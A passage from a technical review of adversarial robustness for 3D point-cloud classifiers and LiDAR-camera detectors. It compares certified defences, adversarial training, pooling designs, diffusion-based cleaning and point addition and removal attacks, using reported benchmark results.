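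Training the classifier on fragments involves no attacks, so it needs no inner PGD loop. For users who cannot retrain the classifier, Zhang, Jia and colleagues put a second network in front of it that reconstructs the full object from each fragment. Certified accuracy was higher than without the second network, but lower than with a classifier trained on fragments.

### Certified sizes and real spoofers

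With 400 groups, even a unanimous vote cannot certify more than 200 added or removed points, or 100 modified ones. The phantom wall at 60 km/h had about 1,000 points, and stationary spoofers have injected several thousand.

Real cars also return far fewer than 10,000 points. The rear of a car 15 metres away returns at most about 900 points to a dense sensor. At 25 points per group, that makes 36 groups, which can certify robustness to no more than 18 added or removed points. At 30 metres, the rear returns about 225 points, which make nine groups, and the limit drops to four.

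A vote over separate groups cannot certify against the removal attacks measured on the VLP-16 and the AT128, which erased well over half the points in the attacked sector. A cloud of $n$ points has at most $n$ occupied groups, so the vote can never certify the loss of more than half the points, even if the classifier could recognise an object from a single point. PointCert also lost accuracy in tests where the attack deleted thousands of points, because its groups shrank. PointGuard did better in those tests because its samples kept their full 256 points.

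The proofs are also broader than necessary because they cover changed points that no sensor could record, while *ATLAS* bases its limits on what spoofing hardware has achieved. A delayed echo stays on its beam, so hashing the beam's direction instead of the point's coordinates would keep a shifted point in its group. The point could then change one vote instead of two, which would double the certified number of shifted points. Zhang, Jia and colleagues suggest better hash functions as future work but do not discuss this one.

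Phantom objects fall outside these certificates for a different reason. The proofs cover only the label of an object already cut out of the scan, and they can't apply to a phantom in an empty lane because it has no correct label.

### Small shifts and deformations

Counting changed points also fails when every point moves slightly. Moving a point by a millimetre changes its hash, so PointCert counts ordinary measurement noise across a scan as a change to every point.

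Randomized smoothing, a standard certificate for images, is better suited to small shifts. It adds random noise to many copies of the input and takes a vote over the predictions. *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (Zhou, Wang and Chen, 2025) reports that on ModelNet40 it certified nothing beyond a total displacement of 0.02, measured as the square root of the sum of all squared shifts. The paper's own method, FreqCert, groups points by their role in the object's overall shape and takes a vote over predictions from 32 overlapping groups of 128 points. Its reported certified accuracy is above zero up to a total displacement of 0.12. Spread evenly over 1,024 points, that is less than 0.004 per point, or under a centimetre on a four-metre car. The PGD budget of 0.05 per coordinate allows a total displacement about 23 times larger.

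Even this small guarantee lacks a valid proof. One step relies on the inequality $2x + x^2 < x/2$, which is false for every positive $x$. The argument also limits only which points change groups, but a group that keeps all its points can still vote differently because those points have moved.

Other certificates cover deformations that apply one formula to the whole object. *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (2021) calculates bounds on each layer's output for all rotations in a range and checks that the correct label always scores highest. It certified PointNet for rotations of up to 5 degrees about two axes and 3 degrees about three, as well as for shearing, twisting and tapering. *3DVerifier* (2022) made this approach faster and more general.

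The clouds in the 2021 work had as few as 64 points, and the certificates weakened as clouds grew. *3DeformRS* (2022) avoided this by using randomized smoothing, which gives only a probabilistic guarantee. *TPC* (2022) used a similar method to certify 80.1% of objects against twists of up to 60 degrees, with 99.9% confidence. Certificates against rotations and twists matter for objects that a sensor sees from unfamiliar angles, but they do not cover spoofing that adds or erases points.

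### Detectors and sensor fusion

A certificate for a detector has to cover the label, the box's position, the matching of predicted to real boxes, and the post-processing that removes duplicates (*LipSSD*, 2026). According to the same paper's review, formal verification does not yet work for large detectors and datasets, and smoothing is too slow where a detector must respond quickly. *LipSSD* limits how much a detector's output can change when its input changes, but it tests the result with attacks and does not provide such a certificate.

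Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *COMMIT*, certified detectors that combine a camera with LiDAR. They add random noise to both inputs, run the detector many times and take the median of each output number, such as the confidence or a box coordinate. An attack can move this median only so far. If it changes the image by a distance $M_x$ and the cloud by $M_p$, and the noise has standard deviations $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_p$, the new median cannot fall below the old percentile

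$$q = \Phi(-s), \qquad s^2 = (M_x/\sigma_x)^2 + (M_p/\sigma_p)^2,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $s \ge 0$ is the combined size of the change, measured against the noise. If $s$ equals 1, for example, this is the 16th percentile.

The attacker in this study can rotate the car in front or change its distance. Because a rotation moves many points a long way, Huang and colleagues split the range from −30 to 30 degrees into 0.1-degree steps and drew 1,000 noisy samples for each. They used 62 scenes from CARLA, a driving simulator. The table gives the share of scenes in which they could certify that the confidence score for the car stays above 0.8 ("detected") and that the IoU of its best box stays above 0.5 ("box").

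| Detector | Input | Detected, ±10° | Box, ±10° | Detected, ±30° | Box, ±30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | camera | 75.8% | 0% | 75.8% | 0% |
| SECOND | LiDAR | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs | both | 88.7% | 100% | 50.0% | 53.2% |
| FocalsConv | both | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Some of the certified results of zero reflect real failures. With noise added, SECOND's confidence fell below 0.8 in every scene under attack, even though its boxes were well placed. FocalsConv's zero for boxes at 10 degrees instead comes from a loose bound, since its boxes passed every attack in that range. When the distance varied from 10 to 15 metres, CLOCs was the only one of the four with certified results above zero on both measures.

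The guarantee holds with 95% confidence and assumes that the largest distortion within each small step occurs at the ends of the step, which Huang and colleagues checked by experiment. Certifying one scene for the full range of rotations takes about 600,000 noisy samples. They propose certifying scenes before deployment, but a certificate for a recorded scene does not apply to a new scene on the road, and it does not cover added or removed points.

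*MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) came closer to modeling a spoofing attack. Its certificate allows an attacker to change a limited number of pixels in each of two images, the camera image and a depth image made from LiDAR data. Like PointGuard, it takes a vote over predictions from many random samples, but it samples each sensor separately and can take fewer pixels from the one that is easier to attack. For road scenes from KITTI, each sample contained 9,000 of the 465,750 camera pixels and 1,000 of the 465,750 depth pixels.

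The network in these tests marked which pixels show free road and did not detect objects, so the certificate does not cover missed cars or phantom boxes. With those sample sizes, a unanimous vote and an untouched camera image, the formula can certify at most about 320 changed depth pixels, roughly a third of the number of points that a car's rear returns at 15 metres.

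## Experiments on single objects: training against shifted points

Certificates for shifted points cover movements of less than a centimetre on a car-sized object. For shifts of up to about 10 centimetres, researchers instead measure accuracy under attack. The result reflects robustness only to the attacks tried, and since 2019 better attacks have overturned several leading results, including some for adversarial training.

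### Filtering and training in 2019

In *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers*, Liu, Yu and Su (2019) compared adversarial training with simple ways of cleaning the input, using 16 easily distinguished classes from ModelNet40. For adversarial training, they attacked every training cloud with a single gradient step and averaged the loss on the clean and attacked versions. One cleaning method deleted points whose average distance to their ten nearest neighbours was more than one standard deviation above the mean.

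A ten-step attack made an undefended PointNet mislabel 74.2% of the objects. Adversarial training halved this to 37.1%, but deleting outliers reduced it to 16.2% and caused errors on only 2.6% of clean clouds. The training also transferred poorly to a slightly different attack, which limited each point's shift separately instead of the total displacement of the cloud. Under that attack, the adversarially trained network had an error rate of 59.1%, compared with 64.5% for the undefended network.

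The test conditions favoured filtering. An attack that limits only the total displacement can move a few influential points so far off the surface that a filter easily finds them. The adversarial training also used single-step attacks, which can leave a network vulnerable to multi-step ones.

Later that year, the same team's *Adversarial Shape Perturbations on 3D Point Clouds* (Liu, Yu and Su, 2019) weakened the case for filtering with three attacks that deform the surface and leave few isolated points. One uses "sink" points that pull their neighbours along, more weakly with distance. Another grows thin sticks out of the object. After outlier removal, the three attacks still fooled PointNet on 82 to 87% of objects. Even an ordinary attack succeeded on 56.9%, with the settings changed to twice the earlier displacement, 100 steps and all 40 classes. The team left adversarial training out of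 these tests, partly because it had done worse than filtering in the first comparison.

### Passing gradients through a filter

DUP-Net, the defence that filters and then refills a cloud, also dates from 2019. Its filter keeps point $i$ only if

$$d_i < \mu + 1.1\,\sigma,$$

where $d_i$ is the point's average distance to its two nearest neighbours, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of these distances over the cloud. A neural network then fills the cloud up to 2,048 points.

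The upsampling network passes gradients like any other network, but the filter makes yes-or-no decisions, which have no useful gradient. In 2020, Sun, Koenig and colleagues solved this by treating the filter's decisions as fixed within each attack step:

1. The program runs the filter on the current cloud and records which points survive.
2. It computes the gradient of the loss through the classifier and the upsampler, back to the surviving points.
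3. It shifts those points, then runs the filter again.

The filter does not move the points it keeps, so the gradient for each of those points is the same before and after the filter. This approximation ignores the chance that a shift changes which points the filter keeps, but rerunning the filter at each step limits the error.

The table shows accuracy under three versions of the attack, each designed against a longer part of the chain.

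| Attack designed against | PointNet alone | With upsampler | With filter and upsampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.0% | 23.9% | 84.5% |
| Classifier and upsampler | 2.3% | 0.0% | 74.7% |
| Full chain | 1.1% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Even plain PGD, with a budget of 0.01 per coordinate (about 2 centimetres on a four-metre car), reduced the accuracy of the full DUP-Net chain to 5.4%. Sun, Koenig and colleagues attribute this to the upsampler, which is sensitive to small shifts of many points.

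GvG-PointNet++, a defence from 2020, is designed to detect manipulated parts of an object. For each local group of points, the network predicts a vector that should end at the object's centre. If the vector ends too far from the true centre, the network discards the group. The designers tested it with an attack that raised only the classification loss, and discarding groups blocked part of that attack's gradient.

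Sun, Koenig and colleagues built two attacks that take the centre predictions into account. The first raises the classification loss while keeping the predicted centres accurate, so the network keeps the manipulated groups. The second attacks only the centre predictions, which makes the network discard so many groups that it can no longer recognise the object. At a budget of 0.05, accuracy was 5.4% under the designers' type of attack, 2.2% under the first new attack and 0.0% under the second.

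### Why pooling matters in adversarial training

With both defences broken, Sun, Koenig and colleagues turned to adversarial training. They used the seven-step training and 200-step test described earlier, both at a budget of 0.05, and PointNet's accuracy under attack was only 16.1%. They traced much of this weakness to max pooling, which keeps only the largest value of each feature.

The choice of pooling affects training. If a feature has the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 9 at five points, max pooling gives 9, median pooling gives 3 and sum pooling gives 19.

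With max pooling, the gradient for this feature reaches only the point with the value 9. This helps the attacker, who can raise the maximum directly, but it hampers the weight update that follows, because in a cloud of 1,024 points the other 1,023 contribute nothing to learning that feature. The gradient also changes abruptly whenever a different point becomes the maximum.

Median pooling stalls the attack used in training, although it seems safer because a few extreme values cannot move a median far. If the median is 3 and the next value up is 4, the gradient reaches only the point with the value 3. Once that value rises above 4, the median stays at 4 until the next point moves as well. In a full cloud, the attack has to push many points past the middle, and the seven steps used in training are too few. The network therefore trains on weak attacks and remains vulnerable to strong ones. Its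 accuracy was still falling after 1,000 attack steps, whereas accuracy with other kinds of pooling levelled off after about 200.

Sum pooling passes a gradient to every point, so both the attack and the weight update work smoothly. But it discriminates less well, because the informative value of 9 gets the same weight as all the others. Small shifts also add up. If an attack raises each of 1,024 values by 0.01, the maximum rises by 0.01, but the sum rises by 10.24.

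| Pooling in PointNet | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 84.6% | 7.5% |
| Max | 80.5% | 16.1% |
| Sum | 76.3% | 25.1% |
| FSPool (sorting) | 82.8% | 29.8% |
| SoftPool (sorting) | 79.8% | 30.1% |
| DeepSym (sorting) | 82.7% | 33.6% |

Attention-based pooling, in which the network learns how much weight to give each point, did about as well as the sum, at 22.1 to 25.4%. It gives a point the same or nearly the same weight for all its features, although the point may matter for one feature and not for another.

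### Sorting the features with DeepSym

Sorting avoids this restriction. The program arranges the values of each feature from largest to smallest, and the network learns a weight for each rank:

$$g_j = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_{ij}\,\tilde F_{ij}.$$

Here $\tilde F_{ij}$ is the $i$-th largest value of feature $j$, and $g_j$ is the pooled result. Max pooling is the special case with weight 1 for the first rank and 0 for the rest, and sum pooling gives every rank weight 1. The pooled result still doesn't depend on the order in which the points are listed, and gradients now reach points at every rank.

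DeepSym, the method that Sun, Koenig and colleagues developed, replaces the single weighted sum with a small network:

1. **Remapping.** A linear layer recombines each point's features. The layer before it sets negative values to zero, so about half the values would otherwise be tied at zero and the sorting would be unstable.
2. **Sorting.** The program sorts the values of each feature across all points, from largest to smallest.
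3. **Condensing.** A network with five layers reduces each sorted list to 512, 128, 32, 8 and finally one number. It uses the same weights for every feature, which limits its size.
4. **Classification.** The resulting numbers, one per feature, go to the final layers of PointNet.

If a cloud has a different number of points, the method stretches or compresses the sorted lists by interpolation. DeepSym increases PointNet's parameter count from 0.8 million to 1.4 million and its running time from 2.2 to 3.1 milliseconds.

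The best result, 47.0% under attack, came from training with 20 attack steps instead of seven, which takes roughly 2.6 times as much computation. With the same training, max pooling reached 18.5% and SoftPool 40.5%. DeepSym also improved the two other simple networks tested, though one rose only from 21.8% to 26.9%.

The team also tried three black-box attacks, which use only the network's outputs. DeepSym's accuracy was 72 to 73% under these attacks, compared with 52.5% under a white-box attack with the same budget. An attacker who knows the weights should do better than one who doesn't, so this suggests that the white-box attack was using meaningful gradients.

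### Pretraining on shape puzzles

*Adversarially Robust 3D Point Cloud Recognition Using Self-Supervisions* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2021) extended adversarial training to more capable networks, including DGCNN and PCT. DGCNN links each point to its nearest neighbours and combines their features, then searches for new neighbours in the next layer. PCT, a point transformer, uses self-attention, so every point can influence every other.

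Before adversarial training, each network learned one of three tasks that need no human labels. In the most successful task, a cloud was cut into 27 or 64 small cubes, which were then shuffled, and the network predicted which cube each point came from. The other two tasks were to predict how far an object had been rotated and to compress a cloud and rebuild it. The team also combined three networks, one pretrained on each task.

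| Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | With best pretraining | Three networks combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 0.3% | 37.9% | 52.1% | 53.5% |
| DGCNN | 3.2% | 62.0% | 67.4% | 69.4% |
| PCT | 2.3% | 49.1% | 51.3% | 57.9% |

*Accuracy on ModelNet40 under a 200-step PGD attack with a budget of 0.05.*

The shuffled cubes were the best task for all three networks. Learning the puzzle and the classification together was less reliable and reduced PCT's accuracy under attack from 49.1% to as low as 40.9%. Sun, Cao and colleagues suspect that rotated and shuffled clouds interfere with the main task because their coordinates differ greatly from those of normal objects.

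PointNet reached 37.9% without pretraining, using ordinary max pooling. A year earlier, with the same budget and number of attack steps, max pooling had given 16.1% and DeepSym 33.6%. The 2021 study used a different learning-rate schedule and varied the training clouds by jitter and translation, whereas Sun, Koenig and colleagues had rotated them at random in the earlier work. They had noticed that accuracy under attack rose when they dropped the rotation. The training setup therefore mattered at least as much as the pooling.

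On ScanObjectNN, a set of real indoor scans with noise and missing parts, accuracy was much lower. After adversarial training, PointNet labelled 69.9% of clean objects correctly, but only 23.7% under attack. Pretraining raised PointNet's accuracy under attack by less than two points, and DGCNN's from 30.9% to 41.3%. LiDAR scans also have missing parts, so pretraining may help with them less than it did with the complete, computer-drawn objects of ModelNet40.

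Sun, Cao and colleagues concluded that DGCNN was the most robust design because it compares points with their neighbours, which limits the damage from a shifted point.

### When black-box attacks do better

Some of the same researchers overturned this conclusion in *PointDP* (Sun, Nie and colleagues, 2022). They attacked adversarially trained networks whose PGD scores equaled the best of 2021. Besides PGD, they used AutoAttack, a white-box method that adjusts its own step size, and two black-box attacks, SPSA and NAttack. SPSA shifts all the points at once in random directions and estimates the gradient from the changes in the output. NAttack searches for a distribution from which it can draw many successful perturbations.

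| Network | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | SPSA | NAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 87.8% | 52.1% | 40.5% | 56.7% | 55.1% |
| DGCNN | 90.6% | 67.4% | 56.4% | 7.8% | 5.4% |
| PCT | 89.7% | 51.3% | 47.2% | 11.4% | 6.5% |

For DGCNN and PCT, the attacks with less information did far more damage. Sun, Nie and colleagues attribute this to the nearest-neighbour search in both networks. The gradient shows how the output changes if each point keeps its current neighbours, but not how a shift changes which points are neighbours, so PGD misses many of the most harmful shifts. This problem, in which a network seems robust because its gradients mislead the attack, is called gradient obfuscation.

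The unreliable gradients caused by the neighbour search affect training as well as testing, because the training attack follows them too. This was partly why Sun, Koenig and colleagues left DGCNN out of their pooling experiments in 2020. In the 2021 study, the team checked robustness with attacks prepared on separately trained copies of each network. These attacks were about 10 percentage points less effective than direct ones, which seemed to confirm the robustness, but the copies had the same neighbour search, so their gradients were equally unreliable.

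PointNet has no neighbour search, and white-box AutoAttack was the strongest of the four attacks against it, so PointNet's 40.5% is the most credible figure in the table. The simplest of the three networks is therefore also the most robust. *A Critical Revisit of Adversarial Robustness in 3D Point Cloud Recognition* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the conference version of the study, calls gradient obfuscation a major limitation of adversarial training for point clouds.

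Some later defences depend entirely on blocked gradients. In *Robust 3D Point Clouds Classification based on Declarative Defenders*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) turned clouds into flat images by dropping one coordinate and rounding the others to whole pixels. Their classifier scored 91.02% both with and without a single-step attack, because a gradient cannot pass through the rounding. When they also wrote the original coordinates into the image as brightness values, which let the gradient through, the same attack succeeded 35.7% of the time. The unchanged score is therefore weak evidence of robustness to attacks such as SPSA, which estimate gradients from the classifier's outputs.

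### Cleaning with diffusion models

PointDP itself is a defence that cleans the input with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic data. It first adds random noise to the attacked cloud $x_a$:

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\;\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise and $\alpha$ sets how much of the original remains. The noise is meant to drown the attacker's careful shifts while leaving the overall shape visible. The diffusion model then removes the noise in small steps, guided by a summary of the shape that a second network computes from the attacked cloud. Sun, Nie and colleagues add only 10 of the 200 noise steps that the model can handle, because more noise would also erase the object. Even so, cleaning lowers accuracy on clean clouds by 4.9 percentage points on average. The classifier needs no adversarial training.

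The team designed adaptive attacks against the full chain. One distorted the summary of the shape, and another passed gradients back through the denoising steps. With a budget of 0.05, the second left accuracy between 73.9 and 79.2% on six networks, including DGCNN and PCT. The paper calls it the strongest adaptive attack, but PointNet's accuracy was lower, at 69.9%, under AdvPC, which uses an autoencoder to find shifts that also fool other networks. The tests that needed the most computation covered only 128 clouds, so each figure has a margin of error of about seven points.

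These results are much better than those for adversarial training, but they may have the same problem. Sun, Nie and colleagues acknowledge that PointDP also relies on gradient obfuscation. They argue that the randomness in every denoising step makes the true gradient very hard to find, but they do not rule out a successful future attack.

*DiffAttack* (2023), an attack on diffusion-based cleaning of images, adds a loss at intermediate stages of the cleaning process and computes the gradient in segments. It outperformed earlier adaptive attacks by a large margin. PointDP's figures from 2022 predate this method, so they are best read as an upper limit on PointDP's robustness. *PCLD* (2024) extends the defence by applying diffusion cleaning to the features inside the classifier as well as to the input, on the assumption that an attacked cloud drifts further from its clean version with every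 layer.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers report higher scores for adversarial training, but mostly under weaker attacks. In *APC*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained three classifiers on a mixture of clean and PGD-attacked clouds. The trained DGCNN scored 87.1% under PGD, almost as high as on clean clouds, but an undefended DGCNN scored 30.6% in the same test, compared with 3.2% in 2021. In *Multimodal Robust Prompt Distillation for 3D Point Cloud Models* (2025), PGD reduced the baseline network's accuracy only from 71.0% to 63.8%, so the 89.1% that the paper's defence scored under PGD is weak evidence of robustness. The same defence scored 40.0% under AdvPC.

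Results can differ widely between papers even for the same network, dataset and attack. The table compares results for DGCNN on ModelNet40 from *APC* and *3D-ANC* (2025) under two attacks designed to keep the object looking natural. KNN penalises shifts that move a point away from its neighbours, and GeoA3 preserves the surface's curvature.

| Attack | Undefended, *APC* | Adversarially trained, *APC* | Undefended, *3D-ANC* | Adversarially trained, *3D-ANC* |
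|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 1.9% | 51.9% | 12.5% | 5.5% |
| GeoA3 | 0.0% | 84.8% | 4.8% | 4.5% |

One paper reports that adversarial training is a strong defence against GeoA3, while the other reports that it does not help at all. Differences in attack settings and training recipes could both contribute to this disagreement, and without a shared protocol the scores are not enough to determine how robust the network is. *APC* tested no transformers, so its scores give no reason to revise the 6.5% that PCT reached under NAttack in 2022.

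Diffusion-based cleaning did better than adversarial training in *3D-ANC*, with 47.3% under KNN and 61.4% under GeoA3. The KNN result is well below the 83.3% that Sun, Nie and colleagues had measured for PointDP on DGCNN under a KNN attack.

*APC* is a cleaning method that uses a small network to compute a correction for each point from its position, its neighbours and the overall shape. The correction is meant to move the point back to where it was. Jung and colleagues trained the network on pairs of clean and attacked clouds, using several kinds of attack, as in the hybrid training of classifiers in *Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023). Cleaning one cloud takes 2 milliseconds, compared with 3.2 seconds for IF-Defense, an older method that reconstructs the object's surface. Averaged over eleven attacks, PointNet scored 84.7% with *APC*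 and 76.1% with adversarial training.

The attacks in this comparison target the classifier and ignore the cleaning step in front of it. IF-Defense averages 80.6% on PointNet here, whereas Sun, Nie and colleagues measured 66 to 70% under PGD with a fixed budget, also without attacking the cleaning step. DUP-Net averages 72.3%, although an adaptive attack had reduced its accuracy to zero in 2020. Jung and colleagues' defense, which scores 84.7%, has not yet been tested against a comparable attack that passes gradients through both the correction network and the classifier.

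## Experiments on single objects: training against added and removed points

PGD's small steps suit shifting points but are harder to apply to adding or removing them, because a point is either in the cloud or missing. There are more than $10^{200}$ ways to remove 200 points from a cloud of 1,024.

### Opposite effects on the pooled features

PointNet's max pooling shows how the two attacks differ. Suppose three points have these values for two features:

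| Point | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Maximum | 0.9 | 0.7 |

A and B are critical points because each supplies a maximum. C supplies neither, so removing it changes nothing. Removing A lowers the first maximum to 0.4. If the attacker instead adds a point with the values 0.6 and 1.5, the second maximum rises to 1.5 and the first stays at 0.9. Adding a point can never lower a maximum and removing one can never raise it, so training on removals alone exposes PointNet to features that are too low but never to any that are too high.

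The damage from removing a point depends on the next-highest value for each feature that point supplied. If B had 0.85 for the first feature, losing A would hardly matter. *IF-Defense* (Wu, Duan and colleagues, 2020) measured how much the choice of points matters on ModelNet40. PointNet labelled 79.4% of objects correctly after losing 800 of 1,024 points at random, but only 40.2% after an attack removed 200 selected points.

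In networks that compare neighbouring points, such as DGCNN, the effects are more complicated. Removing a point there also changes the neighbourhoods, and therefore the features, of the points that remain.

### Making the training examples

To add points, an attack typically starts with copies of critical points and then moves them. The starting position matters because max pooling passes no gradient to a point whose values all lie below the maxima. A copy of a critical point ties for a maximum, so a small move can raise it. The attack then looks for added points $Z$ that minimise

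$$D(P,\,P\cup Z) + \lambda\, g(P\cup Z),$$

where $D$ measures how far the new points lie from the original cloud $P$, and the penalty $g$ falls to zero or below once the network gives the label the attacker wants. A small $\lambda$ keeps the points close to the object, while a large one favours fooling the network. Wu and colleagues added 512 points per cloud and tried ten values of $\lambda$ with 500 steps each. One example thus took up to 5,000 gradient computations, compared with seven for the PGD training described earlier.

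For attacks that add compact clusters, *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* starts from the critical points of objects in the target class. To make a chair look like a bottle, for instance, the attack starts where a bottle's critical points would be. *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds* (2020) let the attack choose any points and searched for the fewest that need to change. About half of the selected points were critical points of PointNet, and about 80% were either critical or among the five nearest neighbours of a critical point.

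Removal needs a score for each point, and *PointCloud Saliency Maps* (2018) obtains one by replacing deletion with a shift. Points near the centre of an object have almost no effect on the label, so moving a point to the centre $\bar{x}$ is much like deleting it. To a first approximation, this move changes the loss by

$$s_i = (\bar{x}-x_i)^{\top}\,\nabla_{x_i}L.$$

Removing the points with the highest scores does the most damage. In the version that Wu and colleagues used, the program deletes the five highest-scoring points, recalculates the scores and repeats, which takes 40 rounds for 200 points. The scores must be recalculated because each deletion can create new critical points. In the example above, B supplies both maxima once A is removed.

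Neither recipe follows the sensor's constraints, because the added points can leave the laser beams and the removal attack picks out individual points.

### Training on shifts alone

Most adversarial training for point clouds uses shifted points, and *Beyond Defenses* (2026) still describes the purpose of such training as reducing sensitivity to small geometric changes. Wu and colleagues tested whether this training protects against other attacks. They trained five networks on clean clouds and clouds with points shifted by PGD, then attacked them with full access to the weights. The networks were PointNet, DGCNN, PointNet++ (which applies PointNet to local neighbourhoods) and two that run convolutions over neighbouring points. Each cell shows accuracy without and with adversarial training.

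| Network | Shifted | 512 added | 100 removed | 200 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 0.0 → 25.4% | 0.0 → 19.3% | 64.7 → 70.1% | 40.2 → 49.0% |
| PointNet++ | 0.0 → 20.0% | 7.2 → 12.3% | 80.2 → 80.4% | 69.0 → 67.1% |
| DGCNN | 0.0 → 11.9% | 1.5 → 6.6% | 75.2 → 75.5% | 55.1 → 55.4% |
| PointConv | 0.0 → 16.6% | 0.5 → 8.3% | 78.0 → 81.0% | 64.0 → 72.3% |
| RS-CNN | 0.2 → 25.8% | 4.2 → 12.1% | 73.3 → 72.5% | 57.0 → 53.0% |

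Training on shifted points helped a little against added points, but its effect against removed points depended on the network. PointNet and PointConv gained more than eight percentage points when the attack removed 200 points, while RS-CNN lost four. Later papers often reprint only the PointNet++ results, which give the impression that adversarial training never helps against removal.

Scores for shifts and additions are low partly because those attacks have no fixed budget. They search for the smallest change that fools the network, so a more robust network may require larger changes without scoring any better. The removal attack deletes a fixed number of points, so its columns are easier to interpret.

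Robustness to random point loss differs from robustness to targeted removal. Adversarial training raised PointNet++'s accuracy from 73.3% to 81.5% when 600 points were missing at random, but did not help when 200 selected points were removed.

### Learning to cope with missing parts

Other methods train on incomplete objects without computing an attack. *Sample-adaptive Augmentation for Point Cloud Recognition Against Real-world Corruptions* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2023) introduces AdaptPoint, in which a second network learns to damage the training clouds by stretching, rotating and moving parts of the object and masking some of the points. A third network checks that the result still looks like a plausible object.

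AdaptPoint also controls the difficulty. If $L(P)$ is the classifier's loss on the original cloud and $L(P')$ its loss on the damaged one, the second network minimises

$$\big|\,1-\exp\big(L(P')-\beta L(P)\big)\big|.$$

This reaches zero when the classifier's loss on the damaged cloud is $\beta$ times its loss on the original. If the original loss is 0.2 and $\beta=2$, the target is 0.4. The value of $\beta$ rises during training, so the damaged clouds become harder to classify as the classifier improves. PGD training instead searches for the highest loss within the budget from the start.

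With AdaptPoint, PointNet++ scored 86.6% after 100 points were removed and 83.6% after 200 were removed, compared with 80.2% and 69.0% without a defence. In tests with random damage to real indoor scans, AdaptPoint reduced errors from missing local parts by 39%, but errors from added local clusters by only 5%. On the computer-drawn objects of ModelNet40, both kinds of error fell by about 60%, so the fact that AdaptPoint masks points and never adds any does not by itself explain the gap on real scans.

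APCT, from Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Target-Guided Adversarial Point Cloud Transformer Towards Recognition Against Real-world Corruptions*, applies the idea of critical points inside a transformer. The network divides the cloud into 64 patches and describes each by 384 features. For every feature, the program finds the two patches with the highest values and gives each a vote. Patch $j$, with $m_j$ of the votes, is then hidden from the attention step with probability

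$$p_j = 0.2\cdot\frac{64\,m_j}{\sum_i m_i},$$

limited to between 5% and 95%. The average patch receives 12 votes and has a 20% chance of being hidden, while one with 36 votes has a 60% chance. The network therefore has to learn from parts of the object that it would otherwise neglect. Training is about 8% slower than without this step, far cheaper than an inner attack loop.

APCT raised accuracy from 80.6% to 84.1% when 100 points were removed and from 69.5% to 76.8% when 200 were removed. On a benchmark of random damage, which sets DGCNN's error at 100, the transformer's error was 76.2 without APCT, 74.5 with ordinary random dropout and 72.2 with APCT. Choosing the important patches, rather than dropping at random, accounted for more than half of the improvement.

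The two methods' scores against added points are harder to believe. AdaptPoint reached 80.8% and APCT 72.9%, although neither trained on attacked clouds. The adversarially trained PointNet++ had scored 12.3% against the same type of attack. Neither account of the tests specifies whether the attacks used the trained network's own gradients, which can greatly affect the score. When Wu and colleagues computed the attack on PointNet, an undefended PointNet++ still scored 87.6% on the resulting clouds.

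### Hybrid training

Ji and colleagues included all three basic changes in adversarial training. They divided the training clouds of each class into three equal parts. They added 200 points to each cloud in the first part, removed 300 points chosen by saliency score from each cloud in the second, and used PGD to shift points in the third by up to 0.20 per coordinate. They then added all the attacked clouds to the training data.

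The test attacks added 100 points, removed 200 or shifted points by up to 0.16. The attacker trained a separate PointNet, computed the attacks on it and used them against eight other networks without knowing the defence. The table shows accuracy for four of the networks. The full pipeline combines hybrid training with outlier removal and a network that reconstructs the object's surface.

| Network | Attack | No defence | Hybrid training | Full pipeline |
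|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | addition | 71.8% | 83.4% | 87.3% |
| PointNet++ | addition | 72.4% | 85.5% | 88.5% |
| DGCNN | addition | 83.7% | 87.8% | 88.2% |
| PointConv | addition | 85.2% | 88.8% | 87.9% |
| PointNet | removal | 59.6% | 77.6% | 80.8% |
| PointNet++ | removal | 71.5% | 85.7% | 83.1% |
| DGCNN | removal | 73.1% | 86.1% | 82.9% |
| PointConv | removal | 76.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |

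Hybrid training improved accuracy under point removal by 10 to 18 percentage points. The full pipeline lost some of this gain on three of the four networks. The outlier filter is a plausible cause, since it deletes more points from a cloud already missing 200. The filter alone reduced accuracy under removal by two to six percentage points on PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN.

The addition attack was weak in this setting. It lowered the undefended PointConv's accuracy by only 3.5 percentage points from its clean score of 88.7%, so a defence had little accuracy to recover.

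Training on PGD shifts did not protect equally against other kinds of shift. With this training, PointNet scored 80.2% under PGD but 53.1% under SIA, an attack that slides points along the object's surface. The undefended network scored 31.4% under SIA. One table in the paper lists 76.3% under SIA for hybrid training, but the full results list that figure for the complete pipeline.

Averaged over all networks and attacks, the full pipeline scored 83.45%, compared with 67.06% without a defence. The average of 79.35% for hybrid training alone is less reliable, because several of its results for the other four networks are identical to those for the surface reconstruction method. More importantly, the attacks targeted a different network from the one under test, so the scores measure how well attacks transfer and give little information about an attacker who adapts to the defence.

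### Comparisons from 2026

Jung and colleagues compared hybrid training with training on PGD shifts alone. Their hybrid recipe combined point removal with two kinds of shift but left out added points, so the results show how training affects robustness to an attack type it doesn't include. The table shows accuracy on ModelNet40's complete objects and on ScanObjectNN's real indoor scans.

| Dataset and network | Removal, shifts only | Removal, hybrid | Added clusters, shifts only | Added clusters, hybrid |
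|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelNet40, PointNet | 59.1% | 75.5% | 80.7% | 84.2% |
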